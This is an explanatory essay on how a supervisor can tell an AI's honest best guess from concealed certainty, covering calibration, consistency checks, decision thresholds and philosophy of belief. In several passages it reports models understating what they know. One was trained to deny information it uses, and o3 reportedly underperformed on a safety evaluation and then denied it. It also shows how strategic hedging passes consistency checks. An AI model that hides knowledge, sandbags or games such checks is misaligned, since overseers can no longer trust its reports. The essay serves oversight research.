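# Acting on a Best Guess versus Concealing a Belief in Calibrated Agents

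## What it means to rely on a claim while professing doubt about it

People and AI systems often act on claims that they do not fully believe. A programmer writes code for the software version that a server most likely runs, and a doctor starts treating the most probable disease before the test results arrive. An agent that says it is unsure and then acts this way may be doing exactly what it should, or it may know more than it admits. Telling these cases apart has become a practical problem in supervising large language models, because they now both answer questions and carry out long tasks that depend on the answers.

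Suppose an assistant works on a company's database. An engineer asks whether a server runs version 13, 14, 15 or 16 of the database software. The assistant answers "probably version 14, about 60%". The engineer then asks for a migration script, a program that moves the data into a new layout, and the assistant writes one that works only on version 14.

The assistant may have given an honest best guess, in which case it thought version 14 was more likely than any other, reported how likely, and built on it because a script has to target some version. Or it may have been nearly certain all along and concealed this by reporting 60%. The reply and the script are consistent with both explanations.

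A supervisor can mistake an honest guess for concealment, or the reverse. The first mistake leads the supervisor to punish doubt, and a model under that pressure can either overstate its certainty or stop answering, which loses correct answers along with wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a simulated model that errs on 25% of questions and reports its confidence accurately. Making it abstain when unsure, often enough to cut errors to 5%, lost 52% of its correct answers. The second mistake lets a model understate what it knows, including what it knows about its own conduct. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

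### Credence, stated confidence and calibration

An agent's *credence* in a claim is the probability it actually assigns to the claim, insofar as it assigns one. Its *stated confidence* is the probability it reports, or the wording it uses in place of a number, such as "probably". If the assistant was honest, both were about 60%. If it was hiding something, its credence might have been 97% while it stated 60%.

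We cannot directly observe a language model's credence, and it is debatable whether a model has anything so definite. Yona and colleagues instead measure "intrinsic uncertainty", which is high when the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. By that standard, an assistant that names version 14 in six of ten fresh conversations and reports 60% confidence describes its uncertainty faithfully.

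The *most likely value* is the answer with the highest credence, but it can still be more likely false than true. For example, if the credences for the four versions are 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, the most likely value has a 60% chance of being false.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of truth. To test it, one groups an agent's claims by the confidence it stated and counts how many in each group are true. Here are 200 answers from an imaginary, perfectly calibrated assistant:

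| Stated confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The database answer belongs in the middle row. If the server does run version 14, the 60% was not a mistake, because 60 of the 100 claims in that row should be true. If 95 of them were true, the assistant would be understating its accuracy, which only a comparison across many claims can show.

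Good calibration does not guarantee that an agent's stated confidence is useful or honest. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that knew exactly which 60 of its 100 answers were right could also say "60%" each time, and it would be perfectly calibrated while misstating its credence in every report. Poor calibration doesn't prove dishonesty either, because an agent can sincerely report a credence that it formed badly. Language models usually err by claiming more confidence than their record supports, rather than less, and *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they are often systematically overconfident.

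### Reliance, hedging and concealment

A *downstream task* is a later task whose result depends on the fact in question, as the migration script depends on the version. *Reliance* on a claim means doing such a task in a way that works only, or works best, if the claim is true. The definition covers only behaviour, so the script relies on version 14 whatever the assistant's credence was. A script that first queried the server and adapted to the result would not rely on that version. Whether relying on a best guess is sensible depends on how bad a failure would be and how easily the agent could check the claim.

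*Hedging* is giving vague or uncertain answers. It is honest when it matches the agent's credence and strategic when it serves to avoid being caught out. *Concealment* is reporting less confidence than one has, in a way that serves to hide what one knows. A model that reports too little confidence is not necessarily concealing anything, since it may have poor self-knowledge or a habit of caution from training.

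How far reliance clashes with a professed doubt depends on what the agent said.

Suppose an agent names an answer and a probability, as the database assistant did. Given that report, one would expect the assistant to write a script for version 14, and a script for version 15 would have been odd. The assistant's behaviour is consistent with its words, and the only open question is whether the probability it stated was too low.

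"I don't know" is harder to interpret. The assistant may find all four versions equally likely, or it may lean towards one without being confident enough to name it. Writing a script for version 14 suggests a leaning, but an assistant that has to pick something could also default to the most widely used version. If the four versions were equally common and the assistant had no information, its picks would succeed about one time in four, and regular success would need another explanation.

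An outright denial of knowledge is harder to reconcile with relying on a claim than an expression of doubt is. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately trained a model to combine denial with reliance. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on 500 examples in which users ask first-person questions about matters such as health and lifestyle, and the replies always suit a user of one gender. Further examples trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, it replied that it had no such information. The researchers then gave it two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender and could not be inferred from the wording. The original model scored near chance, while the trained one did about as well as a model that had the gender stated in its instructions. A model with no information about the user's gender could not have done this,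 so the denial misdescribed what the trained model could use. Because the researchers built in the mismatch, the experiment shows that a model can use information while denying that it has it, but not how often ordinary training produces this behavior.

### Consistency checks and why hedging passes them

The engineer can settle the matter by looking at the server. Supervisors of AI systems often can't check an answer directly, because the question concerns the distant future or because the model is better at the task than any person who might grade it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find errors in such cases. A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to several questions have the logical relation that the true answers must have. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup,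 it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the answers fail the check, at least one of them is wrong, though nobody may know which.

The method found errors in programs of very different strength. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, sometimes gave sharply different evaluations of a position and its mirror image. When GPT-4, then a leading language model, estimated the probabilities of an event and its negation, their sum differed from 100% by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs. Fluri and colleagues also hoped that such checks might expose lies, because they assumed true answers are easier to keep consistent, but they made clear that passing the checks proves little.

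Newer models are still inconsistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of its basic questions correctly but stayed consistent across logical rewordings for only 60.3% of them, rising to 85.4% when the model reasoned first. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on pairs of a statement and its negation. Judged by its first-word probabilities, the model answered "no" to both in 196 of 480 pairs. They stress that calibration would not reveal this. Measuring calibration requires known outcomes and averages over many cases, while a model that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation has contradicted itself whatever the outcome.

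The most complete version of the test treats a model's probabilities as betting prices. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A bettor who buys the parts for 0.7833 and sells the whole for 0.8167 gains about 0.03 whatever the stock does. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated numbers.

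Coherence only requires that answers fit *some* probability distribution, so a hedging assistant can pass. If the database assistant gives 25% to each version, 50% to "14 or 15" and 75% to "not 14", no bettor can be certain of profiting from those answers, even if the assistant has just read the version number off the server. An assistant that is nearly certain but reports 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% also passes, as does one that is fully certain of the wrong version. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about a forecaster who is sure of an absurd outcome, and add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs.

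Even a crude hedge does well. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compiled ten checks and noted that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes three of them:

- negation, because 50% and 50% make 100%;
- paraphrase, because the answer never changes;
- expected evidence, which requires the probability of a claim to equal the weighted average of its probabilities if some other claim is true and if it is false.

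A blanket 50% also satisfies the arithmetic conditions of four more checks. It fails both checks on conditional probability, where half of a half should be a quarter, and one that splits an "or" into mutually exclusive parts. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model needs a consistent picture of the world to pass a wide variety of checks. This is a fair response to the blanket 50%, but it doesn't address the even spread over four versions, which is a probability distribution and passes all ten checks.

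This matters most when developers train on consistency, which is appealing because it needs no answer key. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes such methods that matched training on correct answers, and *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to bring a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour into agreement. But noncommittal answers rarely contradict other answers, and Pres and colleagues, who favour such training, warn that it may yield overly conservative models that "trivially avoid contradiction". They would combine it with rewards for being helpful and specific.

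*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a method that searches a model's internal activity for a signal that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. Assigning both a probability of 0.5 satisfies that requirement perfectly, so the method discourages this empty hedging with a penalty equal to the square of the smaller probability. The penalty is 0.25 for an even split and almost zero for a split of 0.95 and 0.05. But it also applies to honest uncertainty, adding 0.16 for a split of 0.6 and 0.4 however well founded the doubt is.

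It is uncertain how real the danger is. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that had deliberately been given bad habits. The training generally made the models exploit flawed reward schemes less but agree more with users who were wrong (sycophancy). A stable fault can therefore survive consistency training and even grow. The study did not induce strategic hedging, so the worry about it is an inference from what the checks reward.

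Actions are harder to hedge than answers. An assistant can easily assign 25% to each of four versions, but a script has to run on at least one of them, and making it run on all four takes extra work that others can see. A supervisor who doubts a model's professed uncertainty therefore has reason to look at what the model does next. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) observes that a model could hold coherent probabilities and still fail to act on them, and cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' reported probabilities did not fully explain their choices. Such a gap does not necessarily mean that the model is hiding a belief. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiments, a passing remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made one model's forecasts measurably less coherent, and a mismatch between an answer and a script can have an equally trivial cause.

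## When acting on the most likely value is the right decision

The database assistant assigned a 60% probability to version 14 and wrote a script that works only on that version. Whether this was sensible depends on the stakes and the alternatives.

Decision theory handles such questions with *expected utility*. The agent scores how good each possible result of an action would be, multiplies each score by its credence in that result, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that this rule depends on both beliefs and preferences. An observer who doesn't know the agent's preferences therefore can't infer its belief from the action alone.

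### When the agent has to choose something

Suppose the assistant must write a script for exactly one version, and the script has a utility of 1 if that version is the right one and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of targeting a version then equals the assistant's credence in it. If the assistant's credence is 60% in version 14, 20% in version 15, and 10% each in versions 13 and 16, the script for version 14 has an expected utility of 0.6, the highest of the four.

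A penalty for failure leaves this ranking alone as long as every wrong script costs the same. If failure costs L and the credence in the targeted version is q, the expected utility is

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L

and this rises with q, so the most likely value stays in first place. Corso, in *Bayesian Decision Theory*, a set of university lecture slides, makes the point with a program that has to name one of two kinds of fish. If it knows only how common each kind is, and both errors cost the same, it should name the commoner kind every time. No other rule does better.

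Always targeting version 14 succeeds in 60% of such cases. If the agent instead expressed its doubt by spreading its choices, targeting version 14 in 60% of cases, version 15 in 20%, and two other versions in 10% each, it would succeed in only 42% (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01).

The decision depends only on which version has the highest credence. An assistant with a credence of 0.3 in version 14, and less in every other version, should write the same script as one with a credence of 0.99. The script therefore shows which version the assistant considers most likely, but not by how much.

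Many tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade this way. One is SWE-bench, in which models repair software and each repair is scored by whether it passes automatic tests. Training towards such scores rewards a best guess, however low the model's confidence in it.

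### When the agent may decline

Outside such tests an agent can often decline, for example by telling the engineer that it will not write a script until someone confirms the version. Let success earn 1, failure cost L and declining earn 0. Acting is then worth q − L(1 − q), which is at least zero when

q ≥ L/(1 + L).

At a credence of 0.6, acting is right if L = 1, where the threshold is 0.5 and acting gains 0.2 on average. It is wrong if L = 4, where the threshold is 0.8 and acting loses 1.0 on average. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and calculates the loss from a wrong decision as (1 + L) times the distance between credence and threshold, so the loss is small when the two are close. Declining at L = 1 would forfeit 0.2, and acting at L = 4 would forfeit 1.0.

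Only the relative size of the stakes matters. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the decision unchanged. It also shows that someone who wants an agent to act only above a credence of p can set the penalty at p/(1 − p), which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99.

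C. K. Chow published a version of this idea in 1970 for programs that classify items and may reject doubtful ones. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that, under Chow's rule, the program should choose the most probable class unless that class's probability is at most 1 minus the penalty for rejecting, where an error has a penalty of 1. This is the same threshold on a different scale. Declining scores 1 less than success, and failure scores 1 + L less. If the penalty for failure is set to 1, the penalty for declining is therefore 1/(1 + L), and the threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + L) = L/(1 + L).

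An agent that acts when it could have declined reveals a little more about its credence than one that had to choose, because its credence should be above the threshold for acting, but it doesn't reveal how far above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where any probability above 0.8 is enough to justify acting, and whether it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't change the decision.

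Relying on a belief can therefore conflict with a stated credence of 60% only when the stakes push the threshold for acting above 0.6. If a failed migration does four times as much harm as a successful one does good, the assistant should not have run the script at that credence. Either its credence was higher than it said, or it decided badly, or it thought failure would do less harm. The last is common, since an engineer who asks for a script rarely says how bad a failure would be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm but varies with the problem, the application and the users. It recommends writing an explicit threshold into the instructions instead.

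### When the agent can check first

Declining wastes the 60% chance of success, and looking at the server may avoid that waste. Suppose a check costs c, reveals the version for certain, and lets the assistant write the right script. Checking is then worth 1 − c. Subtracting the value of acting unchecked gives

(1 − c) − [q − L(1 − q)] = (1 − q)(1 + L) − c.

Checking first is better than acting unchecked when c is below (1 − q)(1 + L). The first factor is the chance that the best guess is wrong, and the second is the gain from turning a failure into a success. At a credence of 0.6, this threshold is 0.8 if L = 1 and 2 if L = 4. Even at a credence of 0.99, it is 0.05 if L = 4, which may be more than c for a one-line query.

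The value of a check should be measured against the best action available without it, which may be declining. At L = 4, an assistant that cannot check should decline and earn 0 rather than act and lose 1. The check then improves its expected utility by 1, rather than the 2 it would gain over acting unchecked, so if checking uses up 1.5 the assistant should still decline. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. This definition, which goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), covers both cases because declining can be one of the actions. The agent asks the question if the difference exceeds the utility lost by asking.

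Dong and colleagues object to the common shortcut of asking a question whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. In one of their tasks, naming the right animal earned 1 and naming the right disease earned 10. For an agent that is 60% confident, a question that reveals the right answer is worth 0.4 in the animal game and 4 in the diagnosis, so no single confidence level suits both. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, an agent that calculated the value of each question scored 14.14, while one using the best fixed level scored 11.49.

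Checks that give less information are worth less. Suppose the assistant can learn only whether the server runs version 14. If the answer is no, version 15 becomes the best guess at 50%, and at L = 1 a bet at 50% is worth nothing. With this check, the assistant can expect 0.6 instead of the 0.2 it would get by acting at once, so the check is worth 0.4, half as much as one that names the version. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that an answer has no positive value as information if it changes neither the agent's beliefs or permissions nor the value of its later actions. For example, if one script ran equally well on versions 14 and 15, the assistant would have no reason to ask which of the two the server runs.

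Asking a person a question takes their attention, which designers have to quantify. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this by counting words. Messages carry no penalty up to 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice those limits. The agent asks only if the value of asking, minus this penalty, is higher than the value of acting at once.

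In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), each check shrinks the final reward. In the paper's simplest task, a prize lies in one of several boxes, and each look into a box multiplies the eventual reward by a factor γ (gamma) below 1. The paper's rule is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is above γ and otherwise to look into it. With two boxes this rule is optimal, because one look reveals where the prize is. If the more likely box has a probability of 60%, the agent should look when γ = 0.9 and commit when γ = 0.5. With more boxes, the rule can call for a look when committing is slightly better, because finding one box empty can still leave several possibilities. For example, with four boxes at 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% and γ = 0.7, committing at once earns 0.6 on average, while the best plan that starts with a look earns about 0.59.

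### Where planning on the likeliest value fails

All of these results assume that every wrong choice is equally bad. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the server runs version 14 and a 40% chance that it runs version 15. The script for 14 corrupts the data if run on version 15, while the script for 15 stops harmlessly if run on version 14. If a working script scores 1, a harmless stop 0 and corrupted data −5, the script for 14 has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, and the script for 15 has one of 0.4. An assistant could therefore sincerely say that version 14 is more likely and still write the script for version 15.

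Errors can also come in degrees. Suppose a delivery will arrive late by 1 day, 9 days or 10 days, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most likely delay is 1 day, but the mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.1 days. Which figure a planner should use depends on how the cost grows with the size of the miss:

| Planned delay | Chance of being exactly right | Average miss in days | Average squared miss |
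|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (most likely) | 40% | 5.1 | 43.5 |
| 6.1 days (mean) | 0% | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| 9 days (median) | 30% | 3.5 | 25.9 |
| 10 days | 30% | 3.9 | 32.7 |

If only an exactly right figure counts, the planner should use 1 day, the most likely delay. If each day of error does the same harm, the best figure is the median, 9 days, because the delay has at least a 50% chance of being 9 days or less and at least a 50% chance of being 9 days or more. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best figure is the mean, 6.1 days, even though the delay will not be 6.1 days. In both of these last two cases, planning for 1 day is the worst of the four options. A project plan that assumes a 1-day delay would therefore be evidence of poor planning and only weak evidence that the planner secretly felt sure of that delay.

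A long plan can be a bad bet even when each of its assumptions is a good one. Suppose a migration needs five independent things to be true, each with a credence of 0.8. Each is a good bet by itself whenever the loss from failure, L, is less than 4. But the probability that all five are true is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the plan fails about two times in three. It is still the most likely combination, four times as likely as any combination with one particular failure. An agent forced to commit should therefore assume all five, but one that may decline should not act even at L = 1, where the plan is worth −0.34. This result depends on the assumptions being independent. If all five followed from a single fact, such as the engineer's notes being up to date, they would all be true with a probability of 0.8.

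Checking several steps of a plan can be worthwhile even when checking any one of them alone has no value. Suppose that checking a step lowers the agent's utility by 0.15 but also shows how to fix the step. At L = 1, checking one step raises the plan's chance of success to 0.41, still below the threshold of 0.5, so the agent would decline to act. Checking all five steps lowers utility by 0.75 but makes success certain, for a net gain of 0.25. A method that evaluates only one question ahead, such as Dong and colleagues', would assign each check a value of zero and make no checks.

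Ding and colleagues built a coding task with a similar structure. An agent has to load a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which character marks quotations, or whether to skip a header row. The file's name gives hints, and for each of the three features the most likely option has a probability of about 67% on average. If the features are independent, a program that uses the most likely option for all three loads the file correctly only about 30% of the time. But the agent can test a feature or run the program before it commits to an answer. Because each attempt reduces the reward only slightly, starting with the most likely values is a reasonable way to learn the file's format, even if the first run fails.

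A fallback can also be better than acting on the most likely value. If a slower script runs on all four database versions and is worth 0.7, it beats the script for version 14, which at 60% is worth at most 0.6 even if failure does no harm. Another kind of fallback is a backup taken before the migration, which might reduce the loss from failure from 4 to 1 and so lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. The expected value of acting on version 14 at 60% then rises from −1.0 to 0.2, minus the effort of making the backup.

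### Certainty equivalence

For one class of problems, an agent can plan as though a single estimate were certain and lose nothing. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved this result, known as *certainty equivalence*, in the 1950s. In a history of the work, Klein traces Simon's version to a paint factory of the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company, whose managers had to set production, stocks and staffing without knowing future sales. The factory regularly made about 1,500 items, and working with a full probability distribution for sales would have required too much computation for the desk calculators of the time.

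Simon's team approximated the factory's costs with a quadratic function, in which the cost of missing the ideal level grows with the square of the miss. Simon then proved that a planner with such costs can replace each uncertain future quantity with its expected value (its mean) and still find the best action for the first period. Once the team had worked out the decision rule, each month's calculation took five minutes. They estimated that the method would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5% a year.

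The guarantee covers only the first step of the plan, a limit also found in Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). The planner acts for one period, sees what happens, and plans again with new forecasts.

For a single decision the proof takes one line, which the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) set out. If the planner chooses a and the uncertain quantity has mean m, then

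average of (a − quantity)² = (a − m)² + variance of the quantity.

The planner can make the first term zero by choosing the mean but cannot change the variance. In the delivery example, the variance is 17.49, and planning for 1 day adds the square of 5.1, or 26.01, for the total of 43.5 in the table.

The single estimate is thus the mean, which may not be the most likely value. The two are the same for any distribution that is symmetric around a single peak, such as a bell curve, but they are five days apart in the delivery example. The mean is no use for database versions, because nobody can write a script for an average version such as 14.3.

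Plans over many periods need further conditions. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, assume quadratic payoffs, a situation that evolves linearly, and random shocks that follow a bell curve. Under these conditions, more uncertainty lowers the result the planner can expect but leaves the decision rule unchanged, so here too, planners with the same forecasts act alike however uncertain they are. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence* confirms this numerically in a simple model, where raising the noise from 0 to 3 increases the expected loss but doesn't change the best response to the current state.

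The result fails when the agent is uncertain about the effect of its own action. Suppose an agent wants to produce an effect of 1, and each unit of effort yields 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.25. Planning on the average suggests one unit of effort, but the effort that minimises the average squared miss is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, because more effort also magnifies the uncertainty. The result can also fail when the loss grows with the size of the miss rather than its square. *Certainty equivalence* proves that the expected loss from planning on the mean is then at most three times the minimum. In the paper's example, which comes close to this limit, the agent must choose −1 or +1, and the true value is −1 with a probability of 99% and 99 with a probability of 1%. The mean is 0, so planning on it makes the two choices look equally good. Planning on the most likely value selects −1, which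 has an average miss of 1, compared with 2.96 for +1.

Hansen and Sargent also consider an agent that does not trust its own model. Such an agent can optimise exactly as before, but with forecasts it has deliberately skewed towards harmful outcomes. It then acts as if it were more pessimistic than its best model implies, so an observer who inferred its credence from its actions would get the wrong figure. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that the method based on the theorem gives optimal decisions for the simplified world of its assumptions and, at best, satisfactory ones for the real problem.

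### What the plan should contain at 60%

Database versions are distinct options that can't be usefully averaged, so the assistant should start its plan with version 14 as a working assumption, even if it doesn't fully believe it. If the assistant can query the server, it should do so before writing anything, because the query takes almost no effort and is worth 0.8 at L = 1. If it has no access, the script can make the same query when it runs and stop if the version is not 14.

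The script should do more than stop only if the extra work is worth the effort. A branch for version 15 has a 20% chance of turning a result of 0 into a success, so it is worth 0.2. Branches for versions 13 and 16 are worth 0.1 each. If the effort of writing a branch is equivalent to a loss of 0.15, the assistant should write the one for version 15 and leave out the other two. A calibrated agent's plan can therefore leave out possibilities that the agent takes seriously.

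If nobody can query the server, the assistant should go ahead at L = 1. At L = 4 it should decline unless a backup or another safeguard reduces the harm from failure enough. When failure would do serious harm and checking is easy, a script that targets version 14 without a check or a backup does not fit a stated confidence of 60%, though the planner could have written it out of carelessness as easily as out of private certainty.

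## Whether acting on a claim amounts to believing it

A supervisor who sees the database assistant's 60% next to a script that works only on version 14 may feel that the two contradict each other. The feeling rests on an argument, in which p stands for the claim that the server runs version 14:

1. The assistant relied on p.
2. Whoever relies on p believes p.
3. Whoever professes uncertainty about p denies believing p.
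4. So the assistant, which professed uncertainty about p, misreported its belief.

The first premise is true by definition, because the script works only if p is true. If the other two premises are also true, the conclusion follows. The conclusion would still not establish concealment, since people can misreport their beliefs by honest mistake. Whether the other two premises are true depends on what counts as believing, because both use the word "believe".

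### Relying on a claim without believing it

The second premise has some support in philosophy. Ruth Marcus held that to believe a claim is to act, in the right circumstances, as if it were true, and people routinely infer beliefs from conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Heddy, who boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions. She acts as if a hurricane were coming, but the entry describes her as believing only that one *may* be coming. That description is right, because someone who thought a hurricane had a 20% chance of arriving might do the same.

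Bratman (1992) developed a general theory of such cases in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*. To *accept* a claim is to take it for granted in a particular context, and an agent can reasonably do so in one context but not in another. In Bratman's main example, a person planning a building project has only a range of possible costs from each contractor. To decide whether there is enough money to do everything at once, the planner assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the range, but would bet on a lower total. If there are four contractors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of charging the top of the range, the chance that all four will do so is one in 10,000. The planner's assumption is almost certainly false, but relying on it is sensible because running out of money halfway would be much worse than starting with too small a project.

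L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished the two attitudes differently. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that a claim is true, while acceptance is a policy of using the claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, retells Cohen's example of an attorney who believes that a client is guilty but accepts the client's innocence in order to plead before a jury. According to Engel, belief is involuntary, responds to evidence, stays the same across contexts and comes in degrees, whereas acceptance is voluntary, aims at success, varies with the context and is all or nothing. The last difference matters for the database assistant, whose script either targets version 14 or does not. The assistant can write the script on a credence of 60%, but the line of code that assumes version 14 can't express that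 credence.

The planner and the attorney rely on claims that they think unlikely or false. A closer match for the assistant comes from Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. The captain of a defensive team in American football has to guess the opponents' next play. A run through the middle seems most likely, so the captain lines up the defence to stop it, without feeling at all sure that it will come. Alston describes six tendencies that normally accompany a belief:

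- answering yes when asked about the claim;
- feeling that it is so;
- believing what follows from it;
- using it as a premise;
- being surprised if it turns out false;
- acting on it.

Accepting a claim brings much the same tendencies as believing it, except for the feeling. Someone who is sure of the play may act with less hesitation than the captain, but otherwise they differ mainly in that feeling, which is the only item on the list that an observer cannot see. It is not clear what would count as the feeling in a language model.

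Some philosophers doubt that acceptance is a separate attitude. Engel grants that it differs from belief but argues that it depends on belief much more than Cohen and Bratman allow. Someone who thinks rain very unlikely would not accept that it will rain and take an umbrella on that basis, or would be odd to do so. In the building case, Engel suggests that the planner really accepts a claim about how likely the cost is to exceed the estimate, and that this probability comes from the planner's credences. Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* goes further and explains Bratman's examples without acceptance. The planner believes that top-of-the-range costs are unlikely but possible, and badly wants to avoid bankruptcy. This belief and desire explain the cautious budget, and saying that the planner also "accepts" the highest costs adds nothing to the explanation.

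Paglieri's account is simpler and may well be right, but it doesn't support the second premise, because none of the simpler states is a belief that costs will be at the top of the range. Likewise, a credence of 60% in version 14, lower credences in the others and the need to target some version are enough to explain the assistant's script, as the expected-utility calculation showed. The assistant can rely on p without being sure of p, whether one calls that acceptance or just a sensible choice under uncertainty.

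Paglieri still finds a use for the word "acceptance". Believing a claim means being ready to act on it whatever the circumstances, while accepting it means being ready to act on it if some condition holds. For the attorney, the condition is being in court. For the assistant, it might be that the engineer has asked for a script and a failed run would do little harm. On this view, the second premise would require reliance that continues when the condition no longer holds, for example when the engineer asks the assistant to delete the old database permanently.

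### Believing a claim while calling it uncertain

The third premise is also open to doubt, because people often say that they believe things they are unsure of. "I don't know if it'll rain, but I think it will" is an ordinary remark. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre concluded from such remarks that belief is *weak*, meaning it requires neither knowledge nor high confidence. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, use the example of a lottery with 2,000 tickets. Claire holds 500 of them, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Asked who will win, one can naturally reply "I think Claire will", although the chance is only 25%. It would be strange to say that Claire will probably win but that one doesn't think so, though not to say that she will probably win but that one doesn't *know* it.

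If belief is this weak, an agent can believe p and sincerely call p uncertain, so the third premise is false. The philosopher Holguín proposed that to believe something, relative to a question, is for it to follow from one's best guess about that question. This leaves open what makes a guess good. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that guessers trade accuracy against informativeness, since a vague guess is more likely to be true but less informative.

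In their example, Latif has to choose between four law schools. Based on past applicants, the probability that he will choose Yale is 38%, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a reasonable guess, even though it is probably false, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Harvard" and "Yale, Stanford or NYU" are not reasonable guesses, even though the second, at 70%, is more probable than "Yale or Harvard", at 68%. A reasonable guess can therefore be broad or narrow, but it can't include one school while leaving out a more probable one.

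Dorst and Mandelkern derive this pattern from a formula for the expected value of a guess:

value = P × J^Q

Here P is the probability that the guess is true, and Q is the share of the possible answers that it rules out. J is a number of at least 1 that measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. A false guess is worth nothing. If J = 1, the second factor is always 1 and only probability counts, so the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four. As J grows, narrower guesses take over:

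| Guess | Probability | Share of answers ruled out | Value at J = 5 | Value at J = 12 | Best guess when J is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 1.27 | 2.45 | above 10.25 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 2.80 to 10.25 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.67 to 2.80 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1.67 |

"Harvard" is never the best guess, because "Yale" rules out just as many schools and is more probable. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never the best guess either, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also rules out one school and is 18 percentage points more probable.

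With credences of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the database assistant's best guess is "version 14" if J is above about 3.2, and "14 or 15" if J is between about 1.6 and 3.2. An assistant with a credence of 97% in version 14 and 1% in each of the others should guess "version 14" at any J above about 1.04. The two assistants can share a best guess, and on Holguín's account a belief, while differing by 37 points in credence. A supervisor who learns that an agent believes p in this sense therefore learns little about how confident it is.

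A guess alone doesn't show how far it rests on confidence and how far on the wish to be informative. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that phrases such as "definitely", "I think" and "I'd guess, but it's hard to say" show this. "Probably version 14, about 60%" does so with a number. On this reading, the assistant reported a belief and how confident it was, rather than denying that it had one.

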